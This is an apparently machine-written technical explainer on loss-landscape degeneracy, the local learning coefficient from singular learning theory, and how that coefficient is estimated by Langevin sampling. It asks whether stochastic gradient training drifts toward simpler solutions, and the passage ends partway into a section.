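# Loss-landscape degeneracy and whether stochastic gradient training favours simpler solutions

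## What is a degenerate solution, and in what sense is it simple?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training searches for parameter values that make the function fit a set of examples. A large network usually has many such solutions. At some of them, almost any small change to the parameters spoils the fit. At others, many small changes, alone or in combination, leave the fit intact, and researchers call these solutions degenerate. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, uses degeneracy to measure complexity and counts more degenerate solutions as simpler.

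The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), does not explicitly search for such regions. It is an open question whether SGD still drifts towards them once it has fitted the data. This matters because parameter settings that agree on every training example can disagree on other inputs, so the network's behaviour on new data depends on which setting training reaches.

### Loss, minima and the zero-loss set

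The loss measures how badly a network's outputs match their targets. All the examples below use squared error, which is zero when every output is exactly right. Each setting of the network's d parameters is a point w in d-dimensional space, and the loss L(w) is the height of the "loss landscape" at that point. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope of the loss at the current point and takes a small step downhill. SGD does the same, but computes the slope on a small random batch of examples. This slope differs from the slope on the whole training set by a random amount, called the gradient noise, which makes SGD's path more jagged than that of plain gradient descent.

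A minimum is a point from which no small step lowers the loss. In the textbook picture, it is the bottom of a bowl, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the bowl's shape. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue, or the sum of them all (the trace), is a measure of sharpness. If every eigenvalue is positive, the loss rises quadratically in every direction.

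Large networks do not fit this picture. Zhang and colleagues showed that a two-layer network with only 2n + k parameters can fit any labelling of n points in k dimensions (cited in Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). When a network has more parameters than it needs, the settings that fit the training data exactly, called the zero-loss set, typically form curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives instead of isolated points. The loss is constant along this set, so the Hessian has zero eigenvalues there. A degenerate direction is one along which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically, or does not rise at all.

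An example with two parameters shows this. A network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, and the correct output is x itself. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero on the curve ab = 1. At the point (a, 1/a) on this curve, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2(a² + 1/a²). The sharpness, which is the larger eigenvalue, is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although the network computes the same function at both points.

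### Where the degeneracy comes from

The freedom to trade a against b has a counterpart in every network built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying all the weights going into such a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, class this as a global degeneracy because it holds throughout parameter space. Swapping two hidden units also leaves the output unchanged, but it moves the weights to a distant copy of the solution in one jump, so it gives no direction in which they can change continuously. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) attributes much of the degeneracy in sets of equal loss to such symmetries.

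One fitted solution can be simpler than another only if it has freedoms that the other lacks. These extra freedoms arise when part of the network is idle or redundant. Global symmetries, such as the scaling freedom of a ReLU network, cannot make one solution simpler than another because every ordinary parameter setting has them.

A dead ReLU unit is the clearest example of degeneracy. If its input is negative on all the data, it always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the network's output on that data. Its incoming weights can also vary, as long as the unit's input doesn't become positive on any of the data. Similarly, if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the network's output.

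Two hidden units with the same incoming weights are also redundant. Only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so one outgoing weight can grow while the other shrinks by the same amount. If the activation function is smooth, as tanh is, the incoming weights of the two units can also be shifted slightly in opposite directions, in the proportion that makes the effects cancel to first order. The output then changes only as the square of the shift. Near an exact fit, the squared-error loss changes as the fourth power, so this direction is degenerate even though the loss is not constant along it.

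*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) similarly sorts redundant units into three kinds: groups with shared incoming weights whose outgoing weights cancel, groups with shared incoming weights whose outgoing weights have a nonzero sum, and constant units with no incoming weights. In each case, a narrower network could compute the same function. Conversely, under the embedding principle, as stated in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the landscape of a wide network contains the critical points (the places of zero slope) of every narrower one. At these points, some of the wide network's units are redundant.

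Unused rank is the analogue for matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. When a network multiplies its input by W₁ and then by W₂, and the product has low rank, parts of one matrix can feed into directions that the other ignores. Those parts are free to change without changing the product. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to networks with nonlinear units. It shows that each linear dependence among a layer's activations over the training data frees as many directions in parameter space as the next layer has units. ReLU units that switch on and off for the same examples free more directions, because within such a group the two surrounding layers act like a single matrix.

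### Measuring degeneracy by volume

To compare solutions one needs a number. The standard one is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted from Watanabe's theory. Fix a minimum w* and a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the points in that ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

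V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, the whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many nearby settings remain almost as good as w*.

With one parameter w and loss w², the loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the two intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 wide. If ε is then made ten thousand times smaller, the quadratic interval shrinks by a factor of 100 and the quartic interval by a factor of 10.

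For the loss w₁² + w₂⁴, if we measure w₁ in units of ε^(1/2) and w₂ in units of ε^(1/4), the allowed region is the same for every ε. Its area in the original units is therefore a constant times ε^(1/2 + 1/4), so λ = 3/4. By the same argument, each parameter of an ordinary bowl with d parameters contributes a factor ε^(1/2), which gives λ = d/2. Statisticians call a model regular when distinct parameter settings always give distinct predictions and every minimum is such a bowl. All solutions of a regular model with d parameters have λ = d/2, so we cannot use the LLC to rank them.

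When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, as here, their contributions add. Products behave differently, and they are where the logarithm comes in. Take w₁²w₂² on the square from −1 to 1. This is the loss of the two-parameter network above when the correct output is always zero, and its zero-loss set is a cross made of the two axes. Write t for √ε. In one quarter of the square the condition is w₁w₂ ≤ t. For w₁ below t every value of w₂ qualifies, which gives an area t. For w₁ between t and 1, w₂ can go up to t/w₁, and integrating gives a further t · log(1/t). The four quarters together have area

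4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

So λ = 1/2 at the origin, and the single power of the logarithm means m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 the area is about 0.22, against 0.04 for the loss w₁² on the same square, whose exponent is also 1/2. The multiplicity m reflects the extra low-loss area near the point where two branches of the zero-loss set cross. It affects the area less than λ does as ε shrinks, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any power.

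For a product of even powers, λ and m follow directly from the exponents, as Lau and colleagues show in an appendix. Each parameter with power 2k has the value 1/(2k). The smallest of these values is λ, and m is the number of parameters that attain it. For example, w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4 and m = 1. A general loss first needs a change of coordinates that turns it into such products locally. This step, called resolution of singularities, is so hard that exact values are known for only a few families of models. For other networks, researchers estimate the LLC by random sampling around the solution.

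### Why counting flat directions is not enough

Halving the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues gives the same answer as the volumes when every parameter either affects the loss quadratically or does not affect it at all. The following two-parameter losses, each taken at the origin, show how this method fails in other cases.

| Loss near the minimum | Half the Hessian's rank | LLC (λ) | Multiplicity (m) |
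|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The last three losses all have a Hessian of zeros. The Hessian doesn't distinguish an unused parameter from a quartic one, even though the quartic one adds 1/4 to the learning coefficient. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the usual Hessian statistics. The trace and the largest eigenvalue don't reflect degenerate directions, and the rank shows how many there are but not how degenerate each one is.

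Half the rank of the Hessian is a lower bound on the LLC, and half the codimension of the zero-loss set (the dimension of the parameter space minus that of the set) is an upper bound. For w₁² + w₂⁴, the bounds are 1/2 and 1, and the LLC is 3/4.

In deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear units, the upper bound is exact. Hitchcock and Hoogland report this result from work by Lehalleur and Rimányi, and it lets us calculate the effect of unused rank in a small example. Let W₁ and W₂ be 2 × 2 matrices, with eight parameters in total, and let the correct output of the network W₂W₁x be zero for every x. If W₁ is invertible, all four entries of W₂ must be zero, and the same is true for every nearby W₁. Four parameters need exact values, so the LLC is 2. Now suppose both matrices have rank one and W₂ maps the single direction that W₁ produces to zero. The rank-one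 matrices W₁ form a three-dimensional family, and each leaves two dimensions of choice for W₂, so the fitting pairs form a five-dimensional set in the eight-dimensional parameter space. The codimension is 3, so the LLC is 3/2.

Both settings compute the zero function and have zero loss. The LLC is therefore a property of a parameter setting, and it can differ between two settings at which the network behaves identically.

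### What a low LLC has to do with simplicity

Lau and colleagues justify the word "complexity" by counting the bits needed to pick out the low-loss region from the ball around it. Once the loss tolerance ε is small, halving it adds about λ bits, where λ is the LLC. A parameter that affects the loss quadratically adds half a bit per halving, a quartic one adds a quarter of a bit, and an unused one adds nothing. If N_free of the N parameters are unused and the rest all affect the loss quadratically, then λ = (N − N_free)/2. Twice the LLC therefore acts as an effective parameter count, and a solution with a low LLC is simple in the sense that few parameters need precise values.

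The count depends only on exponents. In w₁² + 100w₂², the second parameter needs ten times the precision of the first at any given tolerance, but λ is still 1. Along the curve ab = 1, the LLC is 1/2 everywhere, while the sharpness ranges from 4 upwards without limit. More generally, Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates cannot alter the exponent, because it multiplies small volumes by factors that stay between two fixed positive constants. Hessian-based measures can change under the same transformation. However, λ describes the limit as ε goes to zero, which a network never quite reaches in finite training.

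Bushnaq and colleagues use the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small, to illustrate the difficulty. The quadratic term dominates close to w = 0, where the exponent is 1/2, and the quartic term dominates further out, where the exponent looks like 1/4. The two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is of order c⁴ (the paper prints c^(1/4), evidently a slip). With c = 0.1, measuring at losses well above 0.0001 makes the solution look more degenerate than the strict definition allows. That result may be more useful in practice, but it depends on the chosen scale, and Bushnaq and colleagues regard how to choose the scale as an open problem.

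The definition also doesn't quite match the question about SGD, because the LLC is defined on the population loss (the average over everything the data source could produce), while the zero-loss set is defined on the training loss. The two losses coincide in the hand-worked examples. In a real network, a unit may be inactive on every training example but active on a new one, so a direction in weight space that has no effect on the training loss can still affect the loss on new data.

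### Other meanings of "simple"

Low rank is the notion of simplicity closest to the LLC. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) studies a linear network with d inputs, r hidden units and d outputs. When the network uses its full rank r, the LLC is r(2d − r)/2. For d = 100, the LLC is 950 at rank 10 and 5,000 at rank 100. But the rank of the function does not fully determine the LLC, since the two solutions for the zero function above have LLCs of 2 and 3/2.

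Sparsity, meaning many weights equal to zero, is less closely related to degeneracy. In ordinary linear regression with independent inputs, a coefficient whose correct value is zero must be specified as precisely as any other, so a sparse solution has the same LLC as a dense one. A zero weight lowers the LLC only if it disconnects part of the model and so leaves other parameters free to vary. Bushnaq and colleagues do find a link in the opposite direction, from degeneracy to sparser interactions. For each free direction that comes from linearly dependent activations, or from distinct ReLU units that are active on the same inputs, they can rewrite the network so that one more pair of its internal variables does not interact.

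Having small weights is also different from being degenerate. On the curve ab = 1, the sharpness equals 2(a² + b²), twice the squared length of the parameter vector, so sharpness is lowest where the weights are smallest. Training that moved along the curve from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) would reduce both sharpness and weight size but leave the LLC unchanged. Evidence that training lowers sharpness or weight size is therefore not by itself evidence that it finds more degenerate solutions.

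The last measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest description of the function itself, its Kolmogorov complexity. Lau and colleagues built a one-parameter model to show how far this can diverge from the LLC. The model outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function, f₂ is a random lookup table, and w lies between 0 and 1. The LLC is 1/16 at w = 0, where the model is the lookup table, and 1/2 at w = 1, where it is the identity. By the LLC, the table is much simpler, because the eighth power makes the model so insensitive to w near zero. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived because, they argue, a real network's parameters work more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. It is reasonable to hope they are right, but they offer this as an intuition, and a low LLC does not in general guarantee a short or natural rule.

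### Simple first, or simpler afterwards

"Neural networks favour simple solutions" can mean two different claims about training, which are easy to confuse. One is that networks learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Levine describes an exactly solvable case in which a deep linear network, started from small and suitably aligned weights, learns the strongest component of its target first and the weaker ones later, while the training loss falls in steps. On this account, complexity rises during training until the network fits the data.

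The other claim is that a network which already fits its data goes on to become simpler. Its complexity falls while the loss stays level or improves, which we can call a complexity-lowering phase. A network could do either without the other. For example, it might build up from simple patterns and stay at the first solution that fits. Its final solution would then be fairly simple without any later drift towards simpler ones.

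For this reason, we cannot decide between the claims by comparing finished networks. Lau and colleagues trained the same image classifier with different learning rates and batch sizes and found that the estimated LLC differed between runs even where the training loss had fallen to zero. So solutions that fit equally well can differ in degeneracy, and the settings of SGD affect which one a run reaches, but we cannot tell from the finished networks alone whether the difference arose before or after they fit the data. The theory does not settle this either. Watanabe's theorems establish a preference for low LLC in Bayesian learning, but Levine treats its extension to gradient descent as unproven.

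The pair of 2 × 2 matrices gives a concrete example of simplification after fitting. Suppose training has reached W₂ = 0 with W₁ invertible, where the LLC is 2. Shrinking W₁ until it has rank one would lower the LLC to 3/2, but the loss would stay at zero throughout. The loss therefore does not favour this change, and any push towards it must come from something else in the training process.

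## How is degeneracy measured in a real network?

The definition of the LLC involves a volume in a space with as many dimensions as the network has parameters, often millions, so nobody can compute that volume directly. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC by moving the parameters randomly near the trained solution and measuring how much the loss rises on average. At a degenerate solution, many of these movements raise the loss little or not at all, so the average rise is small.

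### The estimator, step by step

Suppose training on n examples has reached the parameters w*, and L_n(w) is the average loss on those examples. The method draws parameter settings w from the distribution with density proportional to

exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours low loss, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n. The second term pulls back towards w* with strength γ. This pull takes the place of the small ball in the definition of the LLC.

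Lau and colleagues draw the samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added Gaussian noise:

1. Start at w = w*.
2. Pick a random batch of examples and compute the gradient of its loss at w.
3. Move w by (ε/2)·[−nβ·gradient + γ(w* − w)], where ε is the step size, and add Gaussian noise of variance ε to every parameter.
4. Record the batch loss and return to step 2, several thousand times or more.
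5. Discard the early part of the chain, in which the loss is still climbing, and average the remaining losses.

The estimate is then

λ̂ = nβ·(mean sampled loss − L_n(w*)).

With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so a mean rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of 72. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of SGD, which makes the method practical for large networks.

### Why the rise in loss counts directions

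Let t = nβ, and let K(w) be the loss at w minus the loss at w*. We ignore the pull for now. With a single parameter and K = w², the samples have density proportional to exp(−tw²), a bell curve with variance 1/(2t). The mean of K is then also 1/(2t), and multiplying by t gives 1/2. If K = aw², a larger a makes the bowl steeper and the samples spread less, but the mean of K is still 1/(2t).

For higher powers, w·exp(−tK) vanishes far from the minimum on both sides, so the integral of its derivative is zero. Expanding the derivative gives t·E[w·K′(w)] = 1, where E is the average over samples. If K = w^(2k), then w·K′(w) = 2k·K, so t·E[K] = 1/(2k). A quartic direction therefore contributes 1/4, and an unused parameter contributes nothing. When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, the averages add, so the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ gives 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, which is its LLC.

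The general argument uses the integral of exp(−tK) over the neighbourhood. For large t this integral shrinks like t^(−λ)·(log t)^(m−1), matching the volume law, and differentiating its logarithm shows that t·E[K] is approximately λ − (m−1)/log t. The correction for the multiplicity m fades very slowly as t grows. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the case K = u²v², where λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At t = 10,000, with a weak pull centred near the point where the lines u = 0 and v = 0 cross, even perfect sampling would give only 0.43 for t·E[K].

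The choice of temperature has a similar effect. Typical samples have a loss about λ/t above the minimum, so the estimator measures the exponent at that loss tolerance, whereas the LLC is defined in the limit of zero tolerance. For example, the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1 is approximately quartic far from its minimum and quadratic near it. Its true LLC is 0.5, but the estimate without a pull is 0.27 for a thousand examples and 0.44 for a million. A theorem of Watanabe's, which Hitchcock and Hoogland restate, guarantees that the estimate is right on average as n tends to infinity, provided that β is proportional to 1/log n. However, the theorem assumes exact sampling within a bounded neighbourhood, whereas SGLD samples only approximately and a soft pull does not bound the neighbourhood.

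### Tests on networks with known values

Testing the estimator in practice requires networks whose LLC is known by other means. Deep linear networks are the main example. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for the lowest LLC anywhere on their zero-loss set.

Take a network of N weight matrices with layer widths d₀ to d_N, counting the input and output, whose target is a linear map of rank r. Let Δᵢ = dᵢ − r be the spare width of layer i. The formula uses only a set Σ of ℓ + 1 narrow layers. Every Δ in Σ must be smaller than every Δ outside it. The sum S of the Δ in Σ must be at least ℓ times the largest of them, and less than ℓ times the smallest Δ outside. Then

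λ = ½[r(d₀ + d_N) − r²] + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + ½P,

where P is the sum of the products ΔᵢΔⱼ over all pairs of layers in Σ, and a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), with ⌈ ⌉ meaning "round up".

If all layers have the same width d, then Σ contains every layer and the formula reduces to

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N) + a(N − a)/(4N).

For two 2 × 2 matrices and a target of zero, this gives 3/2, the same value as for the rank-one pair in the previous section. For width 100 and rank 10, a single matrix has λ = 5,000, half its parameter count. λ falls to 3,987.5 with two matrices and 3,177.5 with ten, even though the ten-matrix network has ten times as many parameters. Extra depth makes the best solutions more degenerate.

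Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the SGLD estimator against this formula. They built random deep linear networks, generated data from each, and ran the estimator at that network's parameters.

| Approximate parameters | Layer widths | Step size ε | SGLD steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
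| 100,000 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

They report accurate estimates at every size, including when they first trained the network with SGD and ran the estimator at the minimum it found. They plot the relative error for each network but don't give an average. Some chains diverged and were excluded, and computing budgets also limited the number of runs. Hitchcock and Hoogland also point out that Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC on the zero-loss set, and a randomly built solution may have a higher one, so the estimates were compared with a lower bound on the true value.

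Hitchcock and Hoogland removed that weakness by constructing solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate. They used the most degenerate solutions in networks of up to 100 million parameters, and more ordinary ones in networks of up to about 10,000. They then compared five samplers. Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but for plain SGLD a significant fraction of chains diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which scales each parameter's steps according to the recent size of its gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports the same advantage from its own calibration on deep linear networks, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also uses a preconditioned sampler.

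These results support the estimator for linear networks, but it is less clear how far they carry over to nonlinear ones. In a deep linear network the LLC is always half the codimension of the zero-loss set, and Hitchcock and Hoogland note that other models can be more degenerate than that. So the benchmark doesn't test the sampler on directions like w₂ in the loss w₁² + w₂⁴, which adds 1 to the codimension but only 1/4, rather than 1/2, to the LLC.

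The evidence for nonlinear networks is only indirect. Furman and Lau took a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units and compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the whole training set at each step and corrects its own numerical errors. The two agreed closely for training sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that using batches does little harm in a small network, but it doesn't test the formula, because both samplers relied on it. Hitchcock and Hoogland could only check for consistency in a four-layer transformer, a type of network used for language. The preconditioned sampler gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not.

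There is also no proof that the sampling converges. The standard guarantees for SGLD require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast when N is 2 or more. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling as an unexplained empirical fact.

### What changes the estimate

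Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain doesn't spread out in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the chain diverges. Cai calculates the error exactly for the loss u², where the true value is 0.5. When each step takes the chain 10% of the way back to the minimum before noise is added, the estimate settles at 0.526. With 20%, it settles at 0.556.

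The loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others, which makes the step size hard to choose. The steepest direction limits how large a step the chain can take without diverging, so the chain needs many steps to explore the shallow directions. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss has levelled off completely, since even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. They also suggest calculating how often an error-correcting sampler would accept the steps, and tuning the step size until that rate is between 0.9 and 0.95.

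The pull strength matters too. For a direction with loss aw², adding the pull to the calculation above changes the contribution from 1/2 to

½ · 2ta/(2ta + γ).

A direction counts in full only if 2ta is much larger than γ. With a million examples and γ = 1, a direction with a = 10⁻⁴ contributes 0.47 and one with a = 10⁻⁶ contributes 0.06, although both are quadratic with an exponent of 1/2. The pull therefore sets a soft threshold for a, below which a direction adds little to the estimate. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that when only the sampler settings were varied on one trained model, the estimate changed log-linearly with γ at every step size tested.

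The most serious difficulty for studies of training is that a half-trained network is not at a minimum. If the loss still slopes downhill at w*, the samples drift down the slope, and their mean loss can fall below the loss at w*, which makes the estimate negative. Cai shows that when the loss is purely linear with gradient g, the estimate equals −t²‖g‖²/γ, which is unrelated to degeneracy. Negative estimates can also occur at a true minimum if the chain moves into a neighbouring region with lower loss.

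Cai trained five small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and calculated the estimate with different choices for the loss to subtract. The usual choice is the current network's loss. The alternatives were the lowest loss among the samples around the current network and the lowest among the samples around the final network.

| Epoch (pass through the data) | Training loss | Subtracting the current loss | Subtracting the lowest sampled loss | Subtracting the lowest loss near the final network |
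|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 117 | 503 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 91 | 91 |

From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the estimate rises in the third column and falls in the last two, although all three use the same mean sampled losses. Someone looking for a phase in which complexity falls could therefore find one or miss it, depending on which column they use.

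Cai's remedy replaces the mean of the sampled loss with its variance, multiplied by t². In the ideal limit this also equals λ, and it doesn't require subtracting a loss. The random choice of batches inflates the variance and accounted for 77.5% of the raw figure at epoch 40. After correction, the measure fell from 1,385 at epoch 1 to 180 at epoch 40, then rose to 228 by epoch 100. This measure doesn't isolate degeneracy either, because a slope adds t²‖g‖²/γ to it, and the late rise disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss. The evidence comes from only one network design.

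Furman and Lau avoid the slope in another way, by replacing the training targets with the network's current outputs, which makes the current parameters an exact minimum. The resulting estimate measures the degeneracy of the function the network currently computes, rather than its degeneracy under the real training loss. In deep linear networks started from small weights, this estimate rose each time the training loss dropped to a new level.

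### Which comparisons hold up

The absolute value of an estimate means little for a nonlinear network, because it depends on the step size, the temperature and the pull, and there is no true value to calibrate these settings against. Differences between estimates are more trustworthy. Hitchcock and Hoogland checked how often each sampler ranked pairs of networks correctly, and found that the preconditioned samplers ranked them correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. When Lau and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with different learning rates and batch sizes, they kept the sampler settings fixed within each set of runs and removed the rare negative or divergent cases by hand.

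Some bias remains even when the settings are fixed. In the example with the pull, the estimate falls by 0.4 when a direction flattens from a = 10⁻⁴ to a = 10⁻⁶, although the true LLC stays the same. If training flattens many directions this way, the estimated LLC will fall even though no direction has become strictly degenerate.

The sampler's errors may also depend on how degenerate the solution is. In small deep linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at ordinary solutions but estimates that were too low at the most degenerate ones. The preconditioned version gave estimates that were too high at ordinary solutions, but much less so, if at all, at the most degenerate ones. Either pattern would make a move from an ordinary solution to a highly degenerate one look larger than it is. So when a change is measured near minima, with settled chains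 and fixed settings, its direction is reasonable evidence but its size is not.

### Comparison with the Hessian

The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, trace and rank are simpler measures. The first two have a well-known flaw in ReLU networks, where rescaling the weights can change both measures without changing the function. Furman and Lau credit this argument to Dinh and colleagues (2017). Dividing the weights and biases going into a layer of ReLU units by a positive number α, and multiplying the weights coming out by α, leaves the function the same. But a given change to one of the incoming weights now has α times the effect on the output, so at an exact fit the curvature of the loss along that weight is α² times as large. A large enough α can therefore make the trace and the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing any prediction, so a high value of either cannot by itself show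 that a network will do badly on new data.

Rescaling does not change the LLC because, like any smooth and invertible change of coordinates, it alters small volumes only by bounded factors. On the curve ab = 1, the low-loss strip is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but its width shrinks as √ε at both points. Rescaling therefore changes the volume at a fixed tolerance but not the exponent.

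The rank of the Hessian at a minimum also does not change under rescaling, because an invertible change of coordinates cannot turn a zero curvature into a nonzero one. However, the rank does not distinguish directions in which the loss grows quartically from directions that have no effect on the loss.

| Measure | Unchanged by ReLU rescaling | Distinguishes quartic from unused directions |
|---|---|---|
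| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | No | No |
| Hessian trace | No | No |
| Hessian rank | Yes | No |
| LLC | Yes | Yes |

The exact LLC has these properties, but the estimate has them only in part. If the pull toward w* outweighs the loss, the samples form a round Gaussian cloud of variance 1/γ around w*, and the mean rise in loss is about the trace of the Hessian divided by 2γ. A γ that is too large therefore turns the LLC estimator into a measure of sharpness, with the same flaw.

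Furman and Lau tested the estimate on small ReLU networks by varying α over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed constant within statistical error, but only because they scaled the sampler's steps by hand to match α. Without that correction, the steepest directions would have required impractically small steps. In an ordinary trained network the right scaling is unknown, so the sampler has to estimate it as it runs.

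## Does the preference for simple solutions come from the shape of parameter space or from the optimiser?

If trained networks tend to end up at degenerate solutions, there are two possible explanations. The first is that these solutions have more low-loss parameter settings around them, so a procedure that picked at random among well-fitting settings would usually land near one. The second is that the way SGD moves through parameter space leads it towards them. Watanabe proved a version of the first for Bayesian learning, and several groups have compared SGD with random sampling to find out how much of it carries over to SGD.

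### The argument from volume

Bayesian learning starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameter settings chosen before any data arrive. After n examples it multiplies the density at each setting by exp(−n·L_n(w)), where L_n is the average loss on those examples. After normalisation, the result is the Bayesian posterior. The total weight of a region W before normalisation is

Z_n(W) = ∫_W exp(−n·L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

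and the region's free energy is F_n(W) = −log Z_n(W). The region with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability, and the difference between two free energies is the logarithm of the odds.

Watanabe's free energy formula, which Hoogland and colleagues restate, gives the free energy of a small region around a minimum w*:

F_n = n·L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder.

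Here λ is the LLC and m is the multiplicity. The remainder is random but does not grow with n, and it includes the constant c from the volume law and the prior weight of the region.

The λ log n term comes from the volume law. A parameter setting keeps most of its weight only if its loss exceeds the minimum by less than about 1/n. The volume of such settings is about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of this volume is λ log n.

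The formula requires the loss to be a negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the model makes the data. Squared error qualifies if we divide it by twice the variance of the noise that the model assumes in the targets. The examples must be independent draws from one source, and the prior must be positive around w*. Within the region, w* must minimise the population loss and be at least as degenerate as any other minimum there. Some technical conditions must also hold. The formula describes the limit of large n for a fixed network, and n is not guaranteed to be large enough when the network has more parameters than there are examples.

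Suppose two regions have the same training loss and multiplicity, their LLCs differ by 1, and n is 100,000. Their free energies then differ by log 100,000, so the odds favour the simpler region by about 100,000 to 1, ignoring constants. A gap of 1 is small, since two quadratic parameters becoming unused is enough to produce it. The constants can matter, though, and if the simpler region had a thousandth of the other's prior weight, the odds would fall to 100 to 1. For the two ways of computing the zero function with 2 × 2 matrices, the gap is 1/2 and the odds are √n to 1, or about 316 to 1.

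This works only if the training losses are very nearly equal. Two regions that compute different functions can have the same population loss and still differ in training loss by chance, typically by an amount of order 1/√n. The formula multiplies this difference by n, giving a term of order √n, which grows faster than log n. The problem doesn't arise between points on the zero-loss set, because they all have zero training loss.

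Suppose the simpler region has a loss 0.001 higher and an LLC 10 lower. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if the smaller terms cancel, the simpler region has more posterior mass as long as n/log n is less than the LLC gap divided by the loss gap. Here that ratio is 10,000, so the simpler region has more mass until n reaches about 117,000. At n = 10,000, the LLC term favours the simpler region by 92 and the loss term favours the more accurate region by 10. At n = 1,000,000, the figures are 138 and 1,000, so the more accurate region has far more mass.

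All of this concerns Bayesian learning. The formula compares the total weight of regions but doesn't describe a path between them. SGD follows a single path from a starting point, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it need not end at the parameters that are most probable under the posterior.

### When does SGD behave like a Bayesian sampler?

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ shows how much the solutions favoured by volume can differ from those gradient descent finds. It is zero only on the two axes. Away from the origin, the LLC is 1/4 on the axis w₂ = 0, where the loss rises as a fourth power, and 1/2 on the axis w₁ = 0, where it rises quadratically.

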